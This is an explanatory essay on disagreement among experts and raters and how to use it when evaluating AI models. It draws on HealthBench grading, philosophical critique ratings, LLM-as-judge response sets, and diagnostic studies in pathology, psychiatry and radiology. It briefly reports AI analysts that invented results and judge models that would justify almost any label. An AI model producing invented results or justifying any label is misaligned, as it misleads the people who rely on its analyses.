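Annotators who work alone can't ask what the author of a reason meant. Discussion lets them ask, and Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues measured how far it brought scores together. Their LMCA dataset, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), contains 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Few of the underlying debates have an accepted answer, but Cooper and colleagues argue that people can still agree on whether a particular objection is good, much as philosophers on both sides of a debate recognize the same arguments as important. Raters therefore score the critiques, not the positions, from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness and how much the critique damages the position.

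To test the ratings, four people scored the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. A fifth scored 43 of them and a sixth scored 23. They first scored without seeing each other's scores. They then discussed and revised the scores in two meetings, which took seven to eight hours in total, and further in writing. Their instructions were to change a score only for reasons that concerned the position and the critique, not merely because others disagreed.

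Cooper and colleagues then measured each rater's distance from the average of everyone's final ratings. Half of the distance normally comes from the overall score and half from the more specific ones, and a distance of 0 means that the ratings are identical. The ranges below run from the closest rater to the farthest:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 23 critiques that all six people rated | 0.064–0.149 | 0.044–0.065 |
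| All 52 critiques | 0.081–0.127 | 0.058–0.069 |

On all 52 critiques, the farthest rater ended up closer to the average than the closest rater had been at the start. Large differences most often arose because raters had interpreted a position or critique differently, or had different ideas of how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Some disagreements were more substantive, for instance about whether a line of argument was basically right. Large gaps in the correctness score often arose because raters had misjudged by eye what proportion of a critique's claims were true, and they usually settled these gaps quickly.

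Only some of these causes are errors. A rater who misjudged the proportion of true claims made an error, and the discussion corrected it. Two raters who read a vague critique differently may both have scored it correctly under their own reading. If they then agree on a reading and their scores converge, the discussion has resolved an ambiguity without showing that either rater was wrong. Final scores alone would not distinguish these cases, so anyone who uses this test should also record why each score changed.

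In most of the large disagreements, any two raters' final scores differed by at most 0.3. Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned a critique of the position that a lack of money doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government had removed at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Its overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison.

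The last example was a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether the proposal had already taken this objection into account. A defender of the proposal presumably knows that it restricts people's choice of home and thinks equality matters more, in which case the critique adds little.

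The raters' convergence doesn't by itself show that they moved toward the truth. Their distance was measured from the group's own final average, so it would also have shrunk if everyone had deferred to the most confident speaker, as in Sibony's example of the boss who gives the first inflation forecast. The raters were a small group that included the people running the project. Telling raters to ignore mere disagreement may help, but people don't always know why they changed their minds.

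Some evidence, from only one rater, suggests that pressure was not the main cause. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the entire dataset, rechecked most of her 52 ratings before the discussion and before she saw the other raters' scores. This alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. No rater finished closer than 0.058, so at least 70% of her movement toward the average happened before anyone could have pressed her to agree. She could see several AI models' ratings while she did this, but thought they helped much less than rechecking her own work. However, her ratings were part of the final average, and the other raters may have moved toward her, so the figure probably overstates the effect of her recheck.

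Raters with opposite views of a critique's conclusion came to agree closely about the critique's strength, and three disagreements survived hours of discussion. Both facts are further evidence against social pressure as the explanation for the raters' agreement. A stronger test would have two separate groups discuss the same critiques. If the groups arrived at similar scores, they were probably responding to the critiques. Different scores would suggest that the members of each group had been responding to one another. Agreement between the groups would still not be conclusive if all the raters had learned philosophy from the same people and shared blind spots.

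### Supplying the missing information

Some disagreements should disappear once everyone has the same facts. In the triage case of the young woman with a cough, the correct urgency depended on whether she had trouble breathing at rest. If physicians disagree about her urgency but agree once they know this, the missing fact caused the disagreement. If they still disagree, the cause was something else, such as a slip or a difference in values. The ideal experiment would randomly assign physicians to see the case with or without that fact.

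HealthBench offers an indirect version of this test. Physicians marked whether a model's response in a medical conversation met a criterion, and Borgohain and Mariathas call each combination of conversation, response and criterion a case. The data cover 29,511 cases, 34 criteria and 186 physicians, and exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. For 8,526 cases, a separate panel process had already tagged the kind of uncertainty in the conversation, so the graders' disagreements could not have influenced the tags.

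Graders disagreed at a rate of 28% in conversations with uncertainty caused by missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2% in conversations with none. The odds of disagreement, meaning the chance that graders disagree divided by the chance that they agree, were 2.55 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, the odds ratio was 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25), so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. A different set of tags, which recorded only whether a conversation gave enough context, showed a weaker effect in the same direction, with disagreement of 35.3% when context was insufficient and 25.8% when it was sufficient.

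The conversations with missing information may have differed from the others in ways that also cause disagreement, and the odds ratio of 2.55 is not adjusted for such differences. Disagreement ranged from 19.2% on cases about hedging (how a response expresses uncertainty) to 30.0% on cases about whether the model should seek more context. Missing information plausibly makes responses harder to grade, but nobody supplied it in this study, and only an experiment that does so could show how much disagreement would go away.

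Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variance in the physicians' marks, counting a criterion that was met as 1 and one that was not as 0:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' average severity | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criteria | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

They interpret the residual as pattern noise and occasion noise, which would mean that physicians' reactions to particular cases, consistent or not, account for more than four-fifths of the variance. That share is too high because their statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case, so it can't separate disagreement about one response from real differences between responses. Suppose physicians agreed on every case, and half of the responses met a certain criterion. There would be no noise, but the marks for that criterion would still have a variance of 0.25,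 and the model would assign all of it to the residual.

The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. When two physicians mark the same case, the squared difference between their marks is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. Half the average squared difference estimates the variance within a case, just as it estimated occasion noise² when judges sentenced the same defendants twice. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, so this variance is about 0.11. Physicians' average severity accounts for 0.004 of it, leaving 0.106 for their reactions to particular cases. The other 0.042 of the 0.148 residual, more than a quarter, must come from differences between cases about which physicians agreed.

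The physicians' reactions to particular cases therefore account for a little under 60% of the total variance, not 82%. That is still the largest part, so the conclusion that severity matters little in HealthBench stands. But we can't treat all of it as noise, because it includes legitimate differences of opinion as well as slips and marks that a physician would have changed on another day. No physician marked the same case twice, so we can't separate these with the data.

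### Marking every reasonable rating

When a physician has to choose between "met" and "not met", her mark doesn't show whether she thought the other choice was also reasonable. A reply that gives the most important advice only in its last paragraph might deserve either mark. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking graders instead for a response set, meaning every rating they consider reasonable. This would show directly whether a judge who gave a sentence of 8 years would accept a colleague's sentence of 12.

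The first version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, contains a model that separates three reasons why graders give different ratings. They may interpret the item differently, they may make errors, and they may choose differently when they have to pick one of several ratings that they find reasonable. In symbols,

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of graders who would settle on each response set if they worked carefully. E contains the probabilities that a grader with one response set in mind records another by mistake. F contains the probabilities that a grader picks each single rating from a recorded set, and O is the resulting share of each single rating.

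Suppose that, on careful reflection, 30% of graders would accept only a pass for a reply, 20% only a fail, and 50% either. One in ten of this last group overlooks the case for a fail and records only a pass, so the recorded response sets are 35% pass only, 20% fail only and 45% either. If the graders must then choose a single grade, and 80% of those who recorded both choose a pass, the reply gets 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 71% passes. If only 20% of them choose a pass, it gets 44%. The reply passes by majority vote in the first case and fails in the second, although the graders' opinions of it are the same in both.

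An evaluator can't tell from single ratings which situation applies. The reply would also get 71% passes if 71% of graders thought only a pass was reasonable and 29% thought only a fail was. Those graders would disagree outright, whereas half the graders in the first case would accept either grade. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by collecting response sets, which record every grade each grader considers reasonable.

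Evaluators usually choose the AI grader whose grades most often match a single human label for each item. Guerdan and colleagues instead record what share of human graders consider each rating reasonable and measure how far the model's ratings are from those shares. They compared the two approaches using nine commercial models on eleven rating tasks, checking how well the chosen graders decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property such as toxicity is. Their method improved the chosen grader's performance by up to 31%.

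A simplified example shows how the usual method can go wrong. Human graders find both a pass and a fail reasonable for 30 of 100 replies, and only one grade reasonable for each of the other 70. When they have to choose, they pass all 30 borderline replies. Model X agrees with them about which grades are reasonable for every reply, but it fails the 30 when it has to choose. Model Y passes the 30 but gives the wrong grade to 10 of the other 70. Model X matches the humans' single grades 70% of the time and Model Y 90%, so the usual method selects Model Y, even though it gives ten grades that the humans find unreasonable and Model X gives none. Model X's severity on borderline replies would still matter for estimating a pass rate, but this could be fixed by deciding how to count such replies.

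The model makes the strong assumptions that all graders who have the same response set in mind are equally likely to make a mistake, and that all who record the same set are equally likely to choose a given rating from it. The large differences in strictness among the VariErr annotators are a reason to doubt this. An evaluator also can't distinguish a mistake from a considered opinion using a single round of response sets. To estimate E, they would need some of the graders to go through the same items again more carefully.

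Response sets record what people consider reasonable, and people can be wrong about that. A lazy grader can mark every rating as reasonable, which would look like tolerance. An opinionated expert can reject reasonable alternatives. For example, the two physicians who set *k* at 10 and at 50 in the triage example might each accept only their own recommendation, although neither has made a mistake. When experts' response sets overlap, that is good evidence that they could accept each other's answers. When the sets don't overlap, the cause may be an error or a legitimate disagreement between people who feel strongly.

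### Testing a model's own conflicting answers

In the triage example, System A's twenty runs covered the same range as the physicians' answers, from seeing a doctor within a week to going to the emergency department, but that didn't establish whether each answer was defensible. An evaluator could apply all four tests to those runs, although none of the studies above did this with a model's conflicting answers to an open-ended question.

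| Test | What to do with the twenty runs | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Re-judging | Collect the reasons and have the model judge them in new runs | Models' judgments of reasons they wrote for labels chosen in advance (Zuo and colleagues) |
| Discussion | Show the model the reasons for a different answer and let it revise | Human raters only (Cooper and colleagues) |
| Supplying information | Add the missing fact and repeat the runs | Physicians' grades, without adding any facts (Borgohain and Mariathas) |
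| Response sets | Ask for every reasonable recommendation | AI graders' ratings of other models' outputs (Guerdan and colleagues) |

Re-judging is easy to arrange because a new run has no memory of the old one and can't identify the reasoning as its own. But new runs come from the same model and probably share its misconceptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury in all five runs of the discharge case, so a sixth run might well have approved the reasoning. The *EVADE* models would justify almost any label, which is another reason not to trust approvals. Model graders can also contradict themselves from run to run, and *Rating Roulette* measured this inconsistency across different tasks and benchmarks. An evaluator should therefore have the model judge each reason several times, alongside the opposing reasons, and give a rejection more weight than an approval.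 A different model, or a physician, would be more likely to catch a mistake that the runs share.

For the discussion test, an evaluator could take one run that recommended "within a week" and another that recommended going to the emergency department, and show the first run the second run's reasons. If the model switches, it may have noticed something it had overlooked, or it may just be going along with the latest message. Two controls would help separate these explanations. In one, the model sees the other recommendation without reasons. In the other, it sees reasons that contain a mistake planted by the evaluator. If it switches about as often in the controls as it does with the original reasons, switching is no evidence that the final answer is better.

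Supplying the missing information is probably the easiest test to interpret. The evaluator adds to the patient's message that she has no trouble breathing at rest, runs the model twenty more times, and then does the same with the opposite fact. If the answers settle on one recommendation in the first version and a more urgent one in the second, the original spread came largely from the gap in the message. Changes in wording can also shift a model's answers, so a third version should add an equally long fact that doesn't affect urgency. Even when missing information explains the spread, the original replies are flawed. A careful reply would have asked about her breathing or made the recommendation conditional on it, rather than silently assuming one thing in one run and the opposite in the next.

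With response sets, the evaluator has the model list every reasonable recommendation on each run and mark its first choice. If nearly every run of System A lists both "within 24 hours" and "emergency department now", and only the first choice varies, the model's assessment of what is reasonable is stable. If some runs list only the emergency department and others rule it out, that assessment is inconsistent. The same split among twenty physicians would not mean that any of them was inconsistent, but it would if one physician gave all the answers, as one model does here.

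Physicians can provide response sets for the same message by marking every recommendation they would accept. This would help with System C, which sometimes recommended home care although none of the twenty physicians chose it. If none of them marks home care as acceptable either, that is much stronger evidence against it than the fact that no one made it their first choice.

Some evaluators may want a cheaper estimate of how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose giving a small sample of items to new human annotators with the same instructions as the model. If *h* is the share of labels on which these people depart from the reference and *m* is the share on which the model does, their method attributes this part of *m* to ambiguity in the task:

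*h* / (*h* + *m*) × *m*

The method does this separately for errors of one step on a scale and for larger ones. This makes sense for triage, where confusing "within 24 hours" with the emergency department is less serious than confusing home care with it. If people and the model each depart from the reference on 20% of items, the formula attributes half of the model's errors to the task. But it uses only the two rates, so the result is the same whether or not those items overlap. The task is a likely cause if the items are the same, but the model probably has problems of its own if they are different. An evaluator with both sets of labels can learn more by comparing them item by item than by using the formula.

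An evaluator can also check any of these tests by including answers with known faults. Suppose physicians read System A's twenty replies and find that two of the four that recommended "within a week" overlooked a symptom in the message. A useful re-judging test would reject those two and keep the others. If the model approves all four, its approval of the remaining sixteen is weak evidence that they are sound.

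## How much human experts vary

Having physicians check each of a model's replies is slow, so an evaluator may prefer to measure once how physicians answer a question and then compare many models with the result. That result is a reference distribution, the shares of a defined group of experts that give each answer. In the triage example, it was 20% for seeing a doctor within a week, 50% for seeing one within 24 hours and 30% for going to the emergency department. Researchers in medicine, social science, law and philosophy have collected data that might serve this purpose, usually while studying something else. Most of the data record each expert's answer only once, so an evaluator can't tell a considered view from a slip.

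### Breast biopsies

Some of the best data come from a study of 115 pathologists in eight US states. Each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per biopsy, so about 29 pathologists read each slide. They chose among four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Three specialists had already diagnosed every slide separately and then settled their differences in meetings. The pathologists matched the specialists' final diagnosis 75.3% of the time. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign slides and 84% for carcinoma in situ, but only 48% for atypia.

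The 75.3% depends heavily on the choice of slides, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult ones. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports that the specialists would confirm an estimated 92.3% of diagnoses in the mix of biopsies that pathologists see in practice. They would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses, considering 53.6% too severe and 8.6% not severe enough. For a woman whose pathologist has just reported atypia, the 38% is more relevant than the 48%, which is based on cases that the specialists diagnosed as atypia.

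Comparisons with other fields also need care. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the 75.3% as background to disagreement among HealthBench's physicians, but that figure measures how often individuals matched a panel, not how often graders of the same reply disagreed.

The panel was also fallible. Before they met, its members agreed unanimously on only 75% of the slides. On slides they later called atypia, their separate diagnoses matched the final one 80% of the time. The researchers found no evidence that the panel's categories predicted patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' did. A pathologist who disagrees with the panel is therefore departing from a respected convention, but may still be right about the patient.

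What makes these data unusual is that 49 pathologists read their 60 slides again at least nine months later. Agreement varied by diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign | 84% | 77% |

Pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings only slightly more often than they agreed with one another. This suggests that much of their disagreement about atypia comes from individual pathologists who could have read the same case either way, rather than from rival schools of thought.

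### Psychiatric diagnoses

Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, its manual of mental disorders, it tested whether two clinicians would give the same patient the same diagnosis. The trials took place at eleven academic centers in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between 4 hours and 2 weeks apart according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*, and neither knew the patient's earlier diagnoses. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports that kappa in adults was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depression (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35).

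At the Houston site, the kappa for major depression was 0.25 and clinicians diagnosed it in about 36% of patients. With this version of kappa, the chance that the second clinician repeats the first one's diagnosis is

prevalence + κ × (1 − prevalence) = 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.52

So when one clinician diagnosed major depression, the other did so only about half the time.

Some of this disagreement reflects differences in evidence, because each clinician interviewed the patient separately. A patient may mention sleeplessness to one and not the other, or feel better a week later. Clinicians also differed in how many diagnoses they recorded. *Part II* gives the example of a patient who meets the criteria for four disorders. If one clinician lists all four and the other lists only post-traumatic stress disorder, thinking it accounts for all the symptoms, they agree on that disorder but not on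 the other three, even though they may have noticed the same symptoms.

Results also varied between hospitals. Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 at one site and 0.34 at another, and for bipolar I disorder it was 0.73 and 0.27. An evaluator's estimate of normal disagreement could therefore depend heavily on which hospital's figures they used.

When doctors diagnose from written cases, differences between interviews can't cause disagreement. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, July 2026) reported the diagnoses of 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases, chosen at random, and picked a diagnosis from a list of 30 in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. About 210 doctors judged each case. Two doctors who read the same case agreed roughly 55% of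 the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48.

That average combines cases with very different levels of agreement. In one case, 94% of the doctors chose bipolar disorder. In another, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. In a third, the doctors were split among schizotypal disorder (38%), autism spectrum disorders (21%), schizophrenia (13%), depression (10%) and obsessive-compulsive disorder (8%). These shares are close to what an evaluator needs from a reference distribution, because many people answered the same question from the same information. But no doctor judged the same case twice or explained the diagnosis they selected.

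Boberg and colleagues infer from the clustering of answers that the disagreement reflects different interpretations of the cases, not random error. The clustering makes blind guessing unlikely, but it doesn't rule out error, because a widespread misunderstanding of the diagnostic rules would also produce clusters. It also doesn't rule out occasion noise, since a doctor who is torn between two diagnoses and picks one on Monday and the other on Friday adds to the same two clusters.

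### Radiologists and surgeons

Published error rates in radiology vary widely with the method used to measure them. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an average of 3–5% in daily work and about 30% in retrospective studies. Part of the gap probably arises because many retrospective studies start with patients who turned out to have cancer and look for signs of it on their earlier scans. In one such study of mammograms described in the review, reviewers who reread the earlier images found evidence of cancer in 41% of cases when they didn't know about the later findings and in 75% when they did. People who check experts' answers for mistakes should therefore not know how the case ended, or they will find mistakes that a competent reader could not have avoided.

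In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 lung CT scans twice. Each radiologist's two readings disagreed on 11 to 21 of the scans, so even the most consistent radiologist's readings differed on about one scan in six. The published kappas, which are harder to interpret than these counts, are 0.48 to 0.83 for a radiologist's own two readings and 0.36 to 0.73 between radiologists. For the most consistent radiologist, the counts of normal and abnormal readings would give a kappa of only about 0.66, not 0.83, so the published values may rest on finer categories or a weighted formula.

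A much larger experiment collected judgments of 324 chest X-ray cases from 227 radiologists, who gave probabilities for up to 104 findings instead of a verdict. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* analyzed 140 of them. Of these, 107 each read 60 cases once, and each case came, at random, with the patient's clinical history, AI assistance, both or neither. This kind of experiment can show how much disagreement goes away when experts receive missing information. The remaining 33 radiologists read cases more than once, but under different conditions, so a changed answer may be a response to new information rather than occasion noise.

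More information doesn't always reduce disagreement among experts. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which neurosurgeons estimated the chance that a patient with a severe brain injury would function independently in six months. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, compared with 10% to 50% among surgeons who also received an evidence-based prognosis.

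Dlugos and colleagues found 14 studies of noise in medical decisions, none of which used the term in Kahneman's sense. They classified eight as showing level noise and seven as showing pattern noise. At one point in the review, however, they equate level noise with any variation between doctors and pattern noise with one doctor's inconsistency, even though some pattern noise is stable. This makes their counts hard to use.

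The review's most useful example is a survey by Rutkow and colleagues, who gave surgeons the same 19 cases on two occasions. In eight of the cases, between 20% and 29% of the surgeons reversed their opinion, and in four cases at least 30% did. The surgeons also disagreed with one another, and more than 90% agreed on only five of the 19 cases. On eight of the survey's nine control cases, more than 95% of the surgeons agreed, so the reversals don't mean that surgeons answer such surveys carelessly.

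### Research teams and conference committees

Scientists have measured their own disagreement by giving many teams the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts the best-known study, in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) summarizes two later projects. In one, 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about immigration and social policy and disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. In the other, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about market quality, and their estimates differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. In a similar brain-imaging project, 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of scans, and no two teams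 processed the data the same way.

The split of 20 to 9 probably overstates the disagreement about red cards. A result counts as significant when its p-value falls below 0.05, so two teams with nearly identical estimates get opposite verdicts if their p-values are 0.04 and 0.06. The teams' numerical estimates are a better reference distribution than their verdicts.

Bertran and colleagues attribute such differences to reasonable choices rather than mistakes. They ran a similar test with AI analysts, which produced 4,946 analyses of three datasets. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results, and the rest still disagreed widely. So removing faulty analyses doesn't necessarily bring the rest into agreement. But the auditor was one of the four models that had done the analyses, so it may have missed mistakes it was prone to make.

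In data analysis, researchers can trace disagreement to particular choices. Gao and Xiao had 150 AI agents estimate how trading in a large investment fund had changed. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points a year. Almost all of that spread came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was no more than 0.25 points. The question didn't specify which measure to use, and an evaluator who recorded only the final estimates would have mistaken that ambiguity for a deep disagreement.

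Peer review provides data on grade disagreement, since several reviewers judge the same paper. In 2014 the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. The conference accepted a little under a quarter of its submissions. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%, so kappa was about 0.26. More than half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Both committees might have thought many of these papers good enough to publish, because a selective conference has to reject some acceptable work. Response sets would show whether they did, but accept-or-reject decisions don't.

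### Judges and philosophers

Court records are plentiful but poorly suited to measuring how much experts differ on the same case. TRAC compared 873 federal judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, the highest median sentence for a judge was at least 16 months above the lowest. At seven courthouses, all the judges had the same median. Other scholars can apply to TRAC for the case-level data, but each defendant normally has one sentencing judge, so the records can't show how other judges would have decided the same case.

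The sentencing experiments described earlier date from the 1970s, before the federal guidelines, so they can't serve as a reference for sentencing today.

The main source for philosophy is the PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in 2020, when about 1,800 philosophers took part. One question was about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone. In 2020, 39% of respondents favored taking both boxes, 31% favored taking only the closed one, and the rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided.

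The survey shows which positions have serious support, so a grader should not fail an essay merely for recommending one box. It is much less useful for judging the essay's quality, because respondents chose positions without giving arguments for them. Some philosophers answered in both years, but a change of answer over eleven years is more likely to be a change of mind than occasion noise.

### What a usable distribution requires

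To serve as a reference distribution, data should come from a defined group of experts who independently answered the same question with the same information. There should be enough of them to reveal minority views, and at least some should have answered twice. Their reasons should be on record, so that someone can check them, and the results should be available item by item. The main data sources compare as follows:

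| What experts judged | How many experts | Did anyone judge twice? | Reasons | Item-level results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 breast biopsies | 115 pathologists, about 29 per slide | Yes, 49 pathologists | No, but ratings of confidence and difficulty | Chart of diagnoses for each slide |
| Patients in the DSM-5 trials | 2 clinicians per patient | No | Symptom checklists | Summaries by site |
| 9 written psychiatric cases | 1,038 doctors, about 210 per case | No | No | Shares for each case; full data not readily available |
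| 324 chest X-ray cases | 227 radiologists | Some, under different conditions | Probabilities only | Yes |
| Shared research datasets | 29 to 164 teams | No independent repeats | Methods of analysis | Each team's estimates |
| 166 conference papers | 2 committees | No | Written reviews | Totals |
| 301,326 federal defendants | 873 judges, one per case | No | No | On application |
| 100 philosophical questions | About 1,800 philosophers | Some, eleven years apart | No | Shares for each question |

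None of these sources meets every requirement. The biopsy data come closest on numbers and repeats, but they concern a choice among a few diagnoses, not open-ended advice.

A small panel of experts can easily miss a minority view. If 10% of experts hold a view, a random panel of 10 will include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a panel of 20 will include none about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A panel needs 29 experts to have a 95% chance of including at least one who holds the view, or 59 if only 5% of experts hold it.

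Estimating the size of a minority takes more experts than detecting it. When six of twenty physicians choose the emergency department, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole profession who would do so runs from about 12% to 54%. With 210 doctors, as in the psychiatric cases, the margin around a share of 30% is about plus or minus 6 points. A model that recommended the emergency department in half its runs would be consistent with the twenty physicians, but not with 210 who split the same way.

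Larger panels also tend to include more accidental answers. Suppose no physician thinks home care is right for a patient, but each has a 2% chance of choosing it by mistake, perhaps by misreading the message. In a panel of 29, the chance that at least one physician chooses it is 44%. A single vote for home care could therefore be a real minority view or an accident. Asking that physician for a reason, or asking again later, would help show which it was.

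### Taking occasion noise out of a distribution

Repeat judgments make it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement between experts is occasion noise. Let *B* be the chance that two different experts give different answers to the same question, and *W* the chance that one expert gives different answers on two occasions. If all experts were equally torn, each would disagree with herself as often as with a colleague, and *W* would equal *B*. If every expert always repeated her answer, *W* would be zero. In general,

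share of disagreement due to occasion noise = *W* / *B*

For atypia, pathologists disagreed with themselves 47% of the time and with one another 57% of the time, so the first rate is about 82% of the second. The ratio is between 70% and 76% for the other three diagnoses. These figures are approximate because the study calculated agreement separately for each diagnosis and more pathologists took part in the first round than in the second. The ratio is similar in the survey of surgeons, at about 70%. If we take the midpoint of each range that Dlugos and colleagues report, surgeons reversed themselves about 23% of the time, and two surgeons would disagree about 32% of the time.

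If these estimates are even roughly right, most of the disagreement in a one-time survey of these experts would remain even if every expert had the same average answer over repeated surveys. This weakens the usual defense of a model whose runs vary, that they differ only as much as experts do, because much of the experts' disagreement may also be unreliability.

An evaluator can go further and correct the shares themselves. Suppose 100 physicians decide twice whether a patient needs the emergency department. Each time, 26 say yes, but they are not all the same people: 17 say yes both times, 18 change their answer and 65 say no both times. Assume that each physician has one settled view and departs from it with the same probability *e* on each occasion. A physician then changes her answer with probability

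2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.18

which gives *e* = 0.1. If *s* is the share whose settled view is yes, the observed share is

*s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e* = 0.26

and *s* is 0.20. The corrected distribution is therefore 20% yes and 80% no. Slips inflated the minority, because there were more physicians on the other side to make them. With the same slip rate, a view that nobody held would still appear in 10% of the answers.

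This correction relies on strong assumptions. Some physicians are more careful than others, and slips may be mostly in one direction, for instance when a symptom is easy to overlook. Experts who remember the case will repeat their earlier answer, making *W* too small, so the nine-month gap in the biopsy study is valuable. A small panel also can't estimate the slip rate well from one question, so an evaluator would have to pool repeated answers to many similar questions.

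A more basic problem is that experts can change their answers without making a mistake. A physician who considers two options equally good may choose one today and the other next month, and be right both times. The correction would assign her to one option and treat half of her answers as mistakes. Collecting response sets on both occasions would avoid this.

The correction also does not remove mistakes that experts make every time, such as giving an outdated drug dose. Only checking their reasoning against the evidence can remove them.

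### Who counts as an expert

Even a perfectly measured distribution depends on whom the researchers asked. Counting only the most experienced people doesn't reliably bring agreement. In the study by Boberg and colleagues, alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for trainees, a difference that chance could explain, and alpha did not vary significantly with years of practice.

Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the specialists' diagnoses 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. The rate was 81% for pathologists whose main post was at an academic center and 74% for those with no academic affiliation. These differences may reflect greater skill, but academic pathologists may also simply be more familiar with the conventions of the three specialists, who were internationally known for research and teaching. Selecting experts by how well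 they agree with a panel narrows the distribution of their judgments but does not guarantee that those judgments are more accurate. Later outcomes, where available, are a better test of accuracy.

National customs raise a similar problem. Dlugos and colleagues cite a study of enlarged prostates in Europe, where plant-based remedies made up 0% to 40% of prescriptions depending on the country, although the guidelines and the frequency of the disease were similar. A distribution for "European urologists" would mix these customs and suggest that any given urologist might well prescribe a plant extract, which would mislead a patient in a country where nobody does. An evaluator should define the group by the place where people will use the model's advice, or report the countries separately.

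In philosophy, even specialists are a doubtful choice of judge. Most philosophers of religion who answered the PhilPapers Survey accept or lean toward theism, while most philosophers overall favor atheism. The specialists may know arguments that others have overlooked, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject. We can't tell which explanation is right from the survey results alone, so relying only on specialists in a benchmark would mean assuming the first.

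### Observed practice as a standard

A distribution of expert answers shows what experts do, which may be wrong. In the psychiatric case that split 41% to 37%, the most popular answer was obsessive-compulsive disorder, but Boberg and colleagues had written the case to meet the criteria for schizophrenia. They argue that many doctors noticed the obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to the psychotic ones, which should have decided the diagnosis because ICD-10 ranks some disorders above others. If they are right, a model that matched the doctors' distribution would break ICD-10's rules more often than it followed them.

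Deciding whether a strange, persistent thought is an obsession or a delusion takes judgment, and a written case may support either reading. Boberg and colleagues describe their own diagnoses as informed points of comparison, not definitive truth. Some of the 41% may have forgotten the ranking, which is an error, while others may have applied it correctly to a different reading of the symptoms. If each doctor had written a sentence of explanation, an evaluator could have counted how many were in each group.

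Experts' decisions also depend on their working conditions. Dlugos and colleagues describe an experiment in which 63% of trainees in obstetrics and gynecology made at least one unsafe clinical decision when researchers distracted them during an operation. A model should not make such decisions as often as clinicians in busy hospitals do.

Evaluators still need evidence of what experts do in practice. Many questions have no outcome to check, and without asking many experts, evaluators must often rely on the opinion of the few who wrote the benchmark. If a fifth of competent physicians repeatedly recommend a treatment, that is a good reason to examine the case for it before marking it wrong. It is a weaker reason to want a model to recommend the treatment in a fifth of its runs, because the share of physicians reflects habit, training and local custom as well as the strength of the case.

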